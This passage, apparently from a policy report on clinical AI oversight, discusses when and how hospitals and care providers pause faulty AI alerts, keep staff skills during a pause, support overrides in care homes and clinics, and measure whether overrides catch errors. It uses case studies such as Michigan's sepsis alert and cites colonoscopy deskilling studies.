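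The hospital's policy can copy the federal bill's list of reprisals almost word for word, including those on schedules and performance reviews, but it should be more precise than the bill about data. The clinical safety lead might see individual records to arrange retraining, while managers conducting appraisals would see only totals for groups large enough that nobody can be identified. Like the bill, the policy should also cover agency nurses and doctors with admitting privileges. An agency nurse on her first night is probably the least likely to challenge an alert, and the hospital can stop booking her without taking formal disciplinary action.

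Protecting staff from lawsuits is more difficult, because a hospital's policy doesn't bind a jury or a professional regulator. The hospital can promise to pay for the legal defence of staff who followed the policy. It can also ask for a clause in the purchase contract that bars the vendor from arguing that a failure to override cancels the vendor's own liability. A large hospital group may get that clause, but a small clinic probably won't. Even without the clause, a nurse who can show that she followed a written procedure, saw the patient and recorded her reason has better evidence of reasonable care than one who has to rely on memory two years later.

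A new chief executive can withdraw a policy, so staff have good reason to want the same terms in a union contract. The employer can't change those terms on its own while the contract runs, and a nurse who believes the employer has broken them can usually take a grievance to an arbitrator instead of relying on the managers who disciplined her.

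## Pausing a whole system and working without it

When a fault affects many patients, somebody has to take the whole system out of use. A policy that protects a nurse who rejects one wrong alert does not help other patients, whose scores may be wrong for the same reason. Switching the system off takes a few minutes, but staff may then have to work without it for weeks, using skills they may have stopped practising.

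### Michigan's sepsis alert

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital paused its AI alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, after nurses reported far too many of them. The first Covid-19 patient had arrived three to four weeks earlier. The alerts came from the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with a widely used electronic record system. The model scores a patient's chance of developing sepsis in the next six hours from 0 to 100, and Michigan alerted staff at a score of 6.

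Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked the nurses' impression against the model's scores in four health systems, including Michigan's. They compared the three weeks before each system's first Covid-19 case with the three weeks after it. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients, but alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

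Researchers have explained the jump in two ways. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute it to dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use. The pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, so the model raised spurious alerts. Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, which left them with sicker patients. Many of the extra alerts may therefore have identified people who were very ill, but Wong and colleagues did not test whether the alerts were accurate.

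The pause was reasonable either way, and a hospital shouldn't have to prove that a model is wrong before pausing it. The treatment steps attached to the alert were designed for bacterial sepsis and might not have suited Covid-19, and the nurses couldn't keep up with the alerts. Karandeep Singh, who led the hospital's committee on clinical AI, said in the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts.

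The pause probably did less harm than it might seem, because the alert had not worked very well. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute summarises a study of Michigan's patients in 2018 and 2019 in which the model missed 67% of those with sepsis while alerting staff to 18% of all patients. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study in which the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment. Its predictions may have depended on doctors' suspicions, as reflected in what they ordered, and doctors still had those suspicions after the hospital turned the alert off.

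### Signs that justify a pause

Michigan acted on what nurses reported, and any hospital should be ready to do the same. It also helps to track the share of patients with alerts rather than the total number of alerts. In the weekly figures that Wong and colleagues published, the total hid the problem at first because the number of patients was falling. An alarm set to go off when the share rose 50% above its usual level would have gone off two weeks earlier than the same alarm applied to the total. Those figures combine 24 hospitals, and a single hospital's would vary more.

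Finlayson and colleagues group the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. Their examples include a routine update to a record system that silently redefines a value, and a merger that brings in patients from rural clinics. The hypothetical hospital could turn such causes into rules like these, with invented thresholds:

| Sign | Possible cause | Rule for the deterioration alert |
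|---|---|---|
| A cluster of errors | The software misreads one type of monitor | Pause on the affected wards after two errors with the same cause in a shift |
| A jump in alerts | An epidemic | Call the clinical lead if the share of patients with alerts is 50% above usual for two days |
| No alerts | A data feed has failed | Check the feed after one silent night on a ward, and pause if it is down |
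| Different patients | A surgical ward starts taking cancer patients | Hide the score for the new group until somebody has tested it on them |
| An update to the software or to equipment that feeds it | The laboratory changes its units | Pause during the change and compare scores before and after |

A lack of alerts is the easiest warning sign to miss because nobody complains about it. If alerts came at random, a ward that averages five a night would get none on about one night in 150, so a single night without alerts justifies a phone call to check the system.

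### Letting anyone stop the process

Virginia Mason Medical Center in Seattle let any employee stop an unsafe process long before clinical AI. It borrowed the idea in 2002 from Toyota, whose assembly workers can halt the production line when they see a defect. Under its Patient Safety Alert system, employees who see something likely to harm a patient must stop what they are doing and report it immediately, and a hotline takes reports day and night. Senior staff then investigate, and the activity can stay stopped until they fix the problem.

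A hospital that copies this system should not treat a rise in reports as evidence that patients are safer. More reports would show that employees are willing to speak up, but harm to patients may not have fallen.

Staff can use their right to stop a procedure only if they notice the danger. In 2004, two years after the system began, Mary McClinton, a patient at Virginia Mason, died after staff injected her with a clear antiseptic they had mistaken for contrast dye. Anyone in the room could have stopped the procedure, but nobody noticed the mix-up.

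The hospital could let any employee demand a decision on whether to pause the deterioration alert. The clinical lead or deputy, whichever was on call, would have 15 minutes to decide. If neither answered, the senior nurse on site could pause the alert until one of them did. Otherwise, a faulty system could run all night because nobody answered the phone. Callers who turn out to be wrong should be thanked and given an explanation, or others may wait for more proof before calling.

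### The first night of a pause

Once the lead orders a pause, the software should replace every score with a message that the alert is off and that a missing score doesn't mean low risk. Somebody also has to phone the nurse in charge of each ward, because an on-screen message reaches only the people who look at it. The evening doctor needs another way to decide whom to see first on the round, since the old list used the scores. Until the alert returns, each shift should tell the next at handover that it is off.

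On the hypothetical wards, a simple points-based score replaces the alert. Nurses already take observations every four hours, and now they add up the points by hand and call a doctor if the total is above a set threshold. They can still call whenever they are worried.

This fallback takes more work than the alert did. If adding up a score takes one minute, scoring 180 patients on six wards three times a night would take nine hours of nursing time. Points-based scores also raise more false alarms, with 7.1 alerts per true case compared with 4.9 in the review cited earlier. Finding six true cases a night would mean checking about 43 alerts instead of 30, which would take seven hours instead of five at ten minutes each. The nightly workload would therefore rise from 5 hours to 16, and the extra 11 hours are nearly a full shift for one more nurse. Anyone who can order a pause overnight also needs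 the authority to call in that nurse.

### Finding the patients affected

The hospital next has to find out when the fault began, which may be days before anyone noticed it. Suppose the laboratory updates its software at 6 a.m. on Monday and starts reporting creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in different units. A worrying result of 180 now appears as 2. In the old units 2 would be an excellent result, so the alert gives patients with failing kidneys a low score. A doctor notices the error at 2 p.m. on Wednesday, 56 hours after the update.

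The digital team lists everyone the software scored in those 56 hours, corrects the units and runs the scores again. Suppose 31 of the 240 patients should have set off an alert and didn't. That afternoon, doctors see the 22 who are still on the wards, because that is too many to leave until morning. Staff phone the six who have gone home. The other three died or went to intensive care, and each case needs a full review and an honest conversation with the patient or family. Patients with falsely high scores can wait, because somebody probably examined them when the alert went off.

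None of this is possible unless the hospital has kept the scores, the data behind them and the version of the software that produced them. Once Article 26 of the EU's AI Act applies to the alert, the hospital will have to keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the system poses a risk, it will also have to suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

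### Approving the restart

Ordering a pause should be quicker than lifting it. The clinical lead can stop the alert without anyone else's approval, even in the middle of the night, but the governance committee should approve the restart, with the lead and a ward nurse present. The committee needs to know what caused the fault, whether the repair works on the hospital's current patients and what staff have to be told.

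Running the software silently, with its scores hidden from ward staff, can answer the second question. Finlayson and colleagues suggest this for a model entering a new setting, and it suits a restart just as well. At six true cases a night, nine nights would give the hospital about 54. If the software caught 43 of them, its detection rate would be 80%, give or take 11 points, which is precise enough to reveal a serious fault but not a small one. The vendor's test results are a poor substitute because the sepsis model's performance varies from one hospital to another, as University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* explains.

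The committee should also set a deadline for deciding whether to restart the tool, because a pause can become permanent without anyone choosing that. In Michigan's case, Wong and colleagues write that the hospital paused the alerts, whereas Finlayson and colleagues write that the committee decommissioned the model. Neither paper describes a restart. Retiring a tool can be the right decision, but the hospital then has to make the fallback permanent and staff it properly.

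### A stop button needs staff who can do the work

Gaube and colleagues use "handover" to mean people taking over from an AI system that has failed or reached the limit of its competence. They treat it as the least demanding form of effective oversight, less demanding than catching errors or working with the AI so well that the pair outperforms either alone. Handover still depends on people being able to do the job themselves.

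Suppose nurses on the hypothetical wards used to spot 70% of deteriorating patients in time without the alert and 80% with it. A fault then lowers the rate with the alert to 60%. Pausing the alert raises the rate back to 70% if the nurses have kept their skill. But if two years of relying on the alert have reduced their unaided rate to 50%, pausing it lowers the rate further, and the hospital's best choice is to keep using software it knows to be faulty. The stop button works perfectly in both cases, but its usefulness depends on whether this kind of deskilling happens. Most of the direct evidence on deskilling comes from colonoscopy.

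### The Polish colonoscopy study

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-marking software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The same 19 endoscopists worked in both periods. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

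| | Before AI | After, on days without AI | After, on days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Share in which the endoscopist found an adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, the endoscopists would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, but they found them in 145. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per colonoscopy hardly changed. Even on days with AI, the detection rate was lower than before the software arrived, though that difference could be due to chance.

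This study was retrospective and observational, so something other than AI could have caused the fall in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers detection, and more of them were men, which raises it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for workload, which also rose. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

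Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argued in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that tiredness or haste could explain the result. Data on how long endoscopists spent looking would have helped test this, but the study had none. The fall was also largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and unusually high rates tend to drop anyway.

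Osmani also doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that people used to AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less when the software was on. A bad habit and a lost skill would both harm patients on the first night of a pause, but the habit is easier to fix. A firm reminder might restore careful looking within days, whereas a lost skill takes practice to rebuild.

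### A different result from Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
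|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the software. The inexperienced group found more polyps while they had it, but adjusting for differences between patients removed almost all of that gain.

The trial is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out deskilling. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall of about five points. These endoscopists also got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also left out polyps under 5 mm, which could be where the effects of less careful inspection appear first.

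*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. The Polish and Norwegian studies may be compatible, however, because the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off after the AI is removed. If so, a pause is most dangerous at the start, when staff still half expect the software to catch what they miss. A hospital should then schedule its extra nurse for the first few nights instead of waiting to see how the wards cope.

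In a third study, Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists at one centre for three years and found no decline in their detection without AI. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, people can improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a decline.

### Losing a skill and never learning it

An endoscopist with 28 years of experience who has become careless while using AI needs a few shifts of practice during a pause to recover old skills. A nurse who qualified after the AI alert was introduced may never have learned to judge unaided which of six patients is getting worse, and needs teaching that nobody can provide during a night shift. This danger grows unnoticed as experienced staff retire and people who have always had the software replace them.

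The Norwegian trial can't show how likely this is, since even its inexperienced endoscopists had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant because it looked back at six endoscopists, some of whom had trained with AI from the start. Those trained with AI had better quality measures in their later independent work, so early access doesn't necessarily stop people from learning. But with only six people, one talented trainee could account for the difference. Software that marks polyps may also teach more than a risk score does, because a box around a polyp shows the trainee what to look for, whereas a nurse can't tell from a score of 82 what she missed.

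### Ways to keep the skill

Gitau argues that institutions must commit to maintaining pathologists' expertise even as AI takes over more of the cases. Hospitals can do this in several ways, but none has strong evidence behind it.

| Method | On the ward | Evidence | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge first, then consult the AI | The nurse records how worried she is before she opens the score | Trials measured accuracy on the day, with mixed results, but not skill months later | Adds a step for every patient |
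| Scheduled sessions without AI | Each ward hides the scores for one shift a week | The Polish centres alternated days, and detection on AI-free days still fell | Patients lose a useful alert on those shifts |
| Delayed access for trainees | New nurses work without scores for their first months | No direct comparison, and the six-endoscopist study points mildly the other way | Takes help from those who may gain most |
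| Downtime drills | The ward practises a pause | Indirect, from experiments in which people experienced a failure during training | Takes staff time, and skill may fade between drills |

Judging a patient before seeing the alert is probably the best everyday habit, because the nurse practises on every patient and the alert stays on. It also leaves a record of her ratings. If they used to predict which patients got worse and no longer do, her skill is slipping, and the hospital can find this out without switching anything off.

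The Polish result is discouraging for scheduled sessions without AI, but it doesn't show that they are useless. Detection might have fallen further if the endoscopists had used AI every day, which no centre in the study did. The endoscopists also got no teaching feedback on their days without AI. Sessions might work better if a senior nurse went over the missed cases afterwards.

Delaying beginners' access to AI could mean more missed disease while they learn, because in Norway the inexperienced endoscopists were the ones who found more polyps with it. A ward can avoid most of this harm by sending a new nurse's alerts to an experienced colleague, who gives her a few minutes to notice the problem herself before stepping in.

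Of the methods listed, only drills also test the phone numbers, paper charts and staffing. Part of the case for drills comes from the Berlin experiment described earlier, in which experiencing missed alarms in training prepared students far better than a warning did.

### A drill for the deterioration alert

The hypothetical hospital runs its drill on one ward of 30 patients, at night, because that is when a pause would be hardest. The software keeps running, but staff on the ward can't see the scores. To avoid experimenting on patients, the hospital has a nurse in another room watch the scores and phone the ward if a real alert goes off and nobody has reached the patient within ten minutes.

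Each ward has about one true case per night, so a two-hour drill would include one only about one time in six. The clinical safety lead therefore adds two simulated patients on paper, one with a worsening chest infection and one who is bleeding but has a normal pulse because of a beta blocker. The results below are invented.

| Time | What happens | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | A nurse reports several strange scores to the on-call lead | An answer within 5 minutes | 4 minutes |
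| 1.40 | The lead orders the pause | All five nurses know within 10 minutes | Four knew, and an agency nurse found out at 2.25 |
| 2.00 | Nurses take observations and add up scores by hand | All 30 patients by 2.45 | 26 patients, with three sums wrong |
| 2.15 | The two simulated patients get worse | A call to the doctor for both within 15 minutes | The nurses called about the infection and missed the bleeding |
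| 3.00 | The safety lead asks for every patient scored since midnight | A list within 15 minutes | 50 minutes, because only the digital team could run the report |
| 3.30 | The alert returns | All five nurses know | All five knew |

Most of these failures are easy to fix. The nurse in charge can tell agency staff about pauses at the start of each shift, a printed chart can make the sums easier, and the safety lead can get access to the report. The missed bleeding is more serious. The points-based score used as the fallback treats a normal pulse as reassuring, just as the software does, so only a nurse who knew what a beta blocker does would have caught the problem. Fixing it requires clinical teaching, followed by another drill with a different patient who has the same kind of hidden sign.

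With two drills a year on each of six wards and two simulated patients per drill, the hospital would see 24 simulated patients a year. If nurses caught 16 of them, the true rate could be anywhere from about a half to 85%, so a small change from one year to the next would be little evidence of a real difference. But if a ward misses both patients in two consecutive drills, the hospital should plan, until that ward improves, to send an experienced nurse there within the first hour of any real pause.

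## Care homes, home care and clinics with few professionals

A hospital ward that struggles while its AI is paused can send for an experienced nurse, but a residential care home at 3 a.m. may have two care workers for 30 residents and no nurse in the building. Home care workers are usually alone in the client's home. In England, neither group needs a professional licence. They help people wash, eat, move about and take their medicines, and some now use software that monitors for falls, scores pain or writes up visits.

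Most care workers have had little clinical teaching, so they are less equipped than nurses to recognise a wrong output. They also have less standing to disagree with it. In the Careworkers' Charity's *Careworkers' guidance and statement of expectations on the responsible use of AI* (2024), workers who met in Oxford wrote that people often ignore their professional opinions, that they often work all day without a break, and that employers often don't pay them for training. Staff turnover is high, so workers who learn from a problem may leave within months, taking that knowledge with them. Many providers are also too small to have a technical department, so nobody on site can find out why a sensor has stopped sending data.

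But a care worker who has helped the same man dress every morning for a year knows how he usually walks, talks and eats. When she overrides the AI, it will often be because she has noticed that something isn't like him, even if she doesn't know the cause.

### Fall and movement monitoring

Care homes in Lancashire and South Cumbria put 800 Nobi lamps in the bedrooms of high-risk residents. The lamp is a ceiling light that detects falls, alerts staff and saves a short series of anonymised images. Lancaster University's *Independent Evaluation of the Nobi lamp pilot in Lancashire and South Cumbria* reports that falls dropped from 1.85 to 1.27 per resident per month, or by about 32% after adjustment, and that staff responded nine minutes sooner. A health minister, Merron (2026), told Parliament in *Social Services* that such technology can reduce falls and "long lies" on the floor by 37% to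 49%.

The lamps themselves supplied the data on falls, so any fall that a lamp missed would be absent from the results. Capstick, Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge in *Evaluation of Nobi Pilot, Lancashire and South Cumbria* that the manufacturer shared those data with the evaluators. Lancaster University's summary gives a "reported" accuracy of 100% for detecting falls, but no count of missed falls or false alarms. Managers shouldn't repeat that 100% in training, because a worker who believes it has no reason to look in on a quiet room.

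A fall-detection lamp might raise a false alarm when a resident kneels to reach a slipper. The worker can see this in seconds and cancel the alarm. If the lamp misses a fall, the worker may still hear a thump, or notice that a resident who always rings for tea at six hasn't rung. Overriding the lamp when it hasn't raised an alarm means going to look, and the home has to keep enough routine checks for that to happen.

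The images can mislead staff too. One home told the evaluators that the images help show whether a resident has hit her head and needs hospital. But if a resident is unusually muddled and takes blood thinners, the worker should call for help even if the images show no knock. Ambulance call-outs fell by about 23% in homes with the lamps, but the drop was smaller and not statistically significant in residential homes, which usually have no nurses on site. Perhaps staff there were less able to judge who could safely stay, though the evaluation doesn't establish the reason.

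In another home, care reviewers agreed to reduce a resident's one-to-one support at night because the lamp was monitoring her. She may well prefer that to having someone sit in her room. But the home has removed the person most likely to notice when the lamp fails. Night staff therefore need the authority to bring back extra checks as soon as the Wi-Fi goes down, without another review.

In people's own homes, the AI's output may be a judgement about how much care they need. London Borough of Sutton's *Access Assure, Technology Enabled Care* describes sensors that track things like nutrition, bathroom visits and sleep. After six weeks, an algorithm summarises the person's independence as evidence of their continuing need for care. Suppose the summary shows regular kitchen activity, but a neighbour has been making the meals and a care worker finds them uneaten in the bin. She knows the summary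 is wrong, but she can't override a council's funding decision. An override here should therefore mean that her written account goes to the reviewer with the summary, and that the council doesn't cut care until someone has resolved the difference.

### Pain and deterioration apps

Some apps score pain in people who can't describe it, using either a phone camera to analyse the face or a checklist that the carer fills in. Others turn observations into a risk score. A camera-based app could give a dangerously low pain score to a woman with Parkinson's disease, which can make the face less expressive. Her carer may notice that she cries out when turned onto her left side and hasn't eaten her breakfast, neither of which the camera recorded.

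To override that score, the worker should only have to report the change and ask for an assessment, without diagnosing anything. As on the hospital ward, dismissing a warning should be harder than raising one. Either the worker or the app can trigger a call, but only a clinician should decide that a high score is wrong, even if the resident looks settled.

Some invented figures show what this rule costs. In a home with 40 residents, two are unwell on a given day. The worker and the app would each notice 60% of unwell residents and each raise a false concern about 5% of the others. If their errors are independent:

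| Who can trigger a call | Unwell residents found | Needless calls per day |
|---|---|---|
| The worker alone | 60% | 1.9 |
| Either the worker or the app | 84% | 3.7 |
| Only both together | 36% | 0.1 |

Letting either the care worker or the app trigger a call finds far more unwell residents but adds about two needless calls a day. Requiring both to agree would be worse than having no app. The actual gain would be smaller if the app relied on the worker's own checklist answers, because some of her mistakes would carry over into its results. It could also make her doubt herself by turning her opinion into a number that looks like an independent measurement.

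### AI-drafted notes and care plans

Care providers already use transcription software to record assessments and create care plans, according to Centre for Care's *AI in care* (2025). The errors can be small and hard to spot. For example, a man may say he manages the stairs "if my wife's behind me", and the draft records that he is independent on the stairs. The software may also leave out his remark that he coughs when he drinks. The worker who heard both remarks is well placed to correct the draft if she reads it soon after the visit. An agency worker who follows the plan a week later wasn't at the visit, so she can't check the plan against what he said.

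*Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026) reports on discussions that the Social Care Institute for Excellence ran in July and August 2026. Participants worried that, as AI moves from transcription to interpretation, records may blur the distinction between what the person said, what the AI inferred and what the practitioner concluded. The discussions included a meeting of 54 people from councils and the care sector, and talks with suppliers. They were not formal research and didn't measure how often such errors occur.

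A worker overriding an AI-generated note should be able to delete an inference, restore an omission and refuse to sign, as well as correct the wording. If she can't tell whether a change to the care plan is safe, the old plan should stay in force until a senior colleague or clinician has checked the new one. The software could help by showing its inferences separately from the transcript.

Some of Lacey's contributors thought that banning these tools could push staff into using AI without supervision. They also worried that students and newly qualified staff who use the tools might never learn to record and analyse a visit themselves. A new worker could write her own short account of each of her first few visits and compare it with the software's draft, which would also teach her what the software tends to leave out.

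### Cameras in psychiatric bedrooms

On mental health wards, healthcare assistants without a professional licence do much of the observing. Many wards in England use Oxevision, an infrared sensor and camera in patients' bedrooms. Staff can use such systems to check vital signs without waking the patient. Oxevision is one of Wells and Park's three case studies. Its maker, Oxehealth, renamed itself and the product LIO in August 2025.

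Oxehealth has claimed that its system saves an average of 2.82 hours per 12-hour shift on a typical ward. If five staff work the shift, that is just under 5% of their 60 hours. In *Oxevision is a tool that helps staff care for patients more safely*, the company also reports gathering feedback from 373 patients at eight providers. It stresses that the system records no sound and that providers can choose whether to keep clear video for up to 24 hours to review serious incidents.

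Some patients and staff support the system. A former patient quoted by the Essex trust EPUT said she finds it hard to ask for help and felt safer because the system could call for it. North Staffordshire Combined Healthcare Trust's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient care* (2025) reports good staff feedback from a pilot on two wards, including on physical health monitoring and patients' sleep.

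Campaigners object to constant filming in bedrooms. Stop Oxevision's *Open letter on the use of Oxevision in inpatient settings* describes the system's use in every bedroom as blanket surveillance without continuing informed consent. NHS England's *Principles for using digital technologies in mental health inpatient treatment and care* acknowledges that healthcare professionals also have concerns about video monitoring. It cites a systematic review which found that current evidence does not support using surveillance technology on these wards to improve safety or care quality, or to reduce costs. The company's figures for staff time saved don't rebut that finding, because staff can save time without making patients safer.

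Official guidance has become more cautious. *Vision-based patient monitoring systems (VBPMS) in mental health wards* (Odunlade, Pithouse and Hasler, 2022), guidance for nurse directors, described the systems as assistive tools that enhance safety. NHS England's principles, published in February 2025, tell providers never to apply such technology to every patient on a ward by default. Providers should seek consent from patients who have the capacity to give it, train everyone who uses the system, including agency staff, and have a plan for withdrawing the system. They shouldn't use it to make up for low staffing. The *Brief guide* (2025) for inspectors from CQC, England's regulator of health and adult social care, also rules out using these systems to cut staff numbers.

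NSUN, a network of people who have experienced mental distress, called the principles vague because they don't oblige trusts to act. Rethink Mental Illness, which published *Our position on Oxevision, the new monitoring system in mental health units* (2023), asked trusts in a 2025 update to pause the system until they could show that they followed the principles. This condition seems reasonable because a trust that can't show how it obtains consent can't convincingly defend itself against the charge of blanket surveillance.

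Both staff and patients need to be able to override Oxevision. A healthcare assistant who is uneasy about a patient should go in whatever the reading, because a patient with a normal pulse may still be crying or frightened. Patients can also withdraw consent. NHS England wants the care plan to explain how, but a patient may do it at 2 a.m. by telling the healthcare assistant to turn the camera off. The assistant needs to be able to do that or have a colleague on duty who can, and the ward needs enough staff to observe the patient in person afterwards.

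### When no clinician can review the output

In parts of sub-Saharan Africa, health services use diagnostic AI because they have too few specialists. Brown and Yamoah (2026), in *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, discuss software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Tanzania, image-based screening in Zambia and symptom-checking chatbots in Ghana. They call a system autonomous if it analyses a patient's data without a clinician's input, produces an output for someone to act on, and does not require human review first.

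The Tanzanian software did reasonably well in an early validation study, with an area under the curve of 0.84. This means it would score a randomly chosen patient with tuberculosis higher than a randomly chosen person without it about 84% of the time. Further tests may correct a wrongly high score, but a patient with a wrongly low score may go home untreated and infect others.

Brown and Yamoah propose that a patient or clinician must be able to ask for a human professional to review any autonomous system's output before anyone acts on it. They say buyers should check for this before signing a contract. They consider purchasing standards the most practical route because African countries had no formal AI regulation in place by 2024. They present their principles as hypotheses and leave open whether clinics with few staff could make an override pathway work.

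The main difficulty is that a clinic that bought the software because it has no radiologist can't send disputed scans to one on site. If the rule blocked the purchase, patients might get no screening at all. But the person or test at the end of the pathway can be elsewhere. A health worker who sees a man with weight loss and a three-week cough could take a sputum sample that day, even if the software gave him a low score. A radiologist elsewhere could review the disputed scans. At three minutes each, reading ten disputed scans would take half an hour, while reading all 100 of a day's scans would take five hours.

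A chatbot user at home may have no health worker either, so the override has to be a short list of danger signs, such as a child being unable to drink, with an instruction to seek care even if the chatbot advises waiting. The list offers little protection if the nearest clinic is a day away, and the health service shouldn't call it human oversight.

### What social care guidance expects of training

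In England, CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* (2026) explains how the regulator will apply its existing rules to AI. CQC expects AI to support human decisions, providers to monitor outputs, and users to be "sufficiently trained and confident", but it doesn't approve products or set a training syllabus, number of hours or test. It also recognises that staff may lack the training to check outputs and that human oversight can add to their workload.

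*AI in Adult Social Care*, a briefing from the disability care providers' body VODG, suggests that inspectors may ask what training staff have had and how they verify decisions. It also expresses doubt that CQC yet has the expertise and resources to assess complex AI systems well. A provider could therefore pass an inspection by showing only that its staff attended training.

Other guidance is more specific about what workers need, but not about how to check that they have it. An article in Care Talk says workers should be able to interpret and challenge AI outputs, and should have time to practise. Social Care Wales' *AI Guide for the social care sector in Wales* includes examples for frontline staff. In England, the government has published guidance for care providers and plans new standards for care technology, including falls technology, within a year of June 2026.

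Funding doesn't match these expectations. Centre for Care's *Investing in digital care skills* (2025) points out that England's list of fundable courses included a dedicated digital award for leaders and managers, but nothing similar for junior staff. Junior staff, who are the most likely to face a wrong output at night, were therefore less likely than managers to get a funded course. The care workers who met in Oxford asked for basic AI awareness to be included in the Care Certificate, the standard induction for new care staff, and for a better-trained contact person at each employer.

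### A minimum arrangement

A small provider can manage with one rule, one phone number and a 20-minute test. The rule could read: "Look at the person first. If you are worried, call, whatever the screen shows. Ignore an alarm only if you can see a harmless reason for it." The employer should put the rule in writing and accept responsibility for any harm that results when staff follow it, as the care workers in Oxford asked.

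The phone number must reach a clinician at any hour. In the invented home above, the worker and the app together would generate five to six calls a day. At ten minutes a call, ten such homes sharing a nurse would need about nine hours of her time a day, which a group could afford but a single home could not. If she doesn't answer within a set time, staff call the out-of-hours doctor or, in an emergency, an ambulance. A clinic with no clinician on site needs a remote reviewer and a second test that its own staff can do.

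For the test, a colleague plays the resident and the worker uses the real equipment:

| What the worker meets | What she should do |
|---|---|
| A fall alarm for a resident who is reaching for a slipper | Go and look, then cancel it |
| A resident on the floor and no alarm | Stay with her, call, and report the faulty sensor |
| A low pain score for a resident who cries out when moved | Call and describe what she saw |
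| A high pain score for a resident who seems settled | Call anyway |
| A draft care plan that leaves out thickened drinks | Restore the instruction before signing |

She makes at least one of the calls for real, so the test also shows whether anybody answers. For a home that takes on 12 new workers a year, testing would take four hours of paid staff time, plus the colleague's time, compared with 240 hours for a 20-hour course. Agency workers can take the test at the start of their first shift, before they are alone with residents.

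## Measuring whether overrides work

A hospital that has trained its staff and rehearsed a pause still needs to know whether people catch the software's errors. The override rate, the share of outputs that staff reject, is the easiest figure to collect because the software can log it automatically, but hospitals can learn very little from it alone.

Suppose two wards each receive 1,000 outputs from the same software, and 50 of each ward's outputs are wrong.

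| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 50) | 30 | 10 |
| Correct outputs rejected (of 950) | 70 | 90 |
| Override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Share of errors caught | 60% | 20% |
| Share of overrides that were warranted | 30% | 10% |

The two wards have identical override rates, but staff miss 40 errors on ward B and 20 on ward A. Telling ward B's staff to override more wouldn't help much. If they doubled their overrides in the same proportions, they would catch 20 errors but would also reject 180 correct outputs.

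*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't prove good oversight. It recommends looking at the reasons for rejections, the time reviewers spend and whether they have the authority to decide freely. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which counting clicks can't measure.

### What drug alerts show

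Hospital staff have been dismissing drug warnings for decades, though most of these warnings come from fixed rules, such as a list of interacting drugs, rather than learned models. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate. For drug interactions alone, the range was 0% to 95%, so a high override rate could mean that clinicians were ignoring bad alerts or good ones. All five studies that looked at harm found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

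In the primary care practices described in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, clinicians accepted 40% of 24,849 interaction alerts. Reviewers examined a sample of 496 overrides and judged 68.2% of them appropriate. The sample came from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, so the percentage may differ for their colleagues.

Reviewing only the overrides leaves out the alerts that clinicians followed. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined both overridden and followed alerts in a sample of 382 drug alerts from an emergency department in Seoul.

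| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alert (28) | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Wrong alert (354) | 340 | 8 | 6 |

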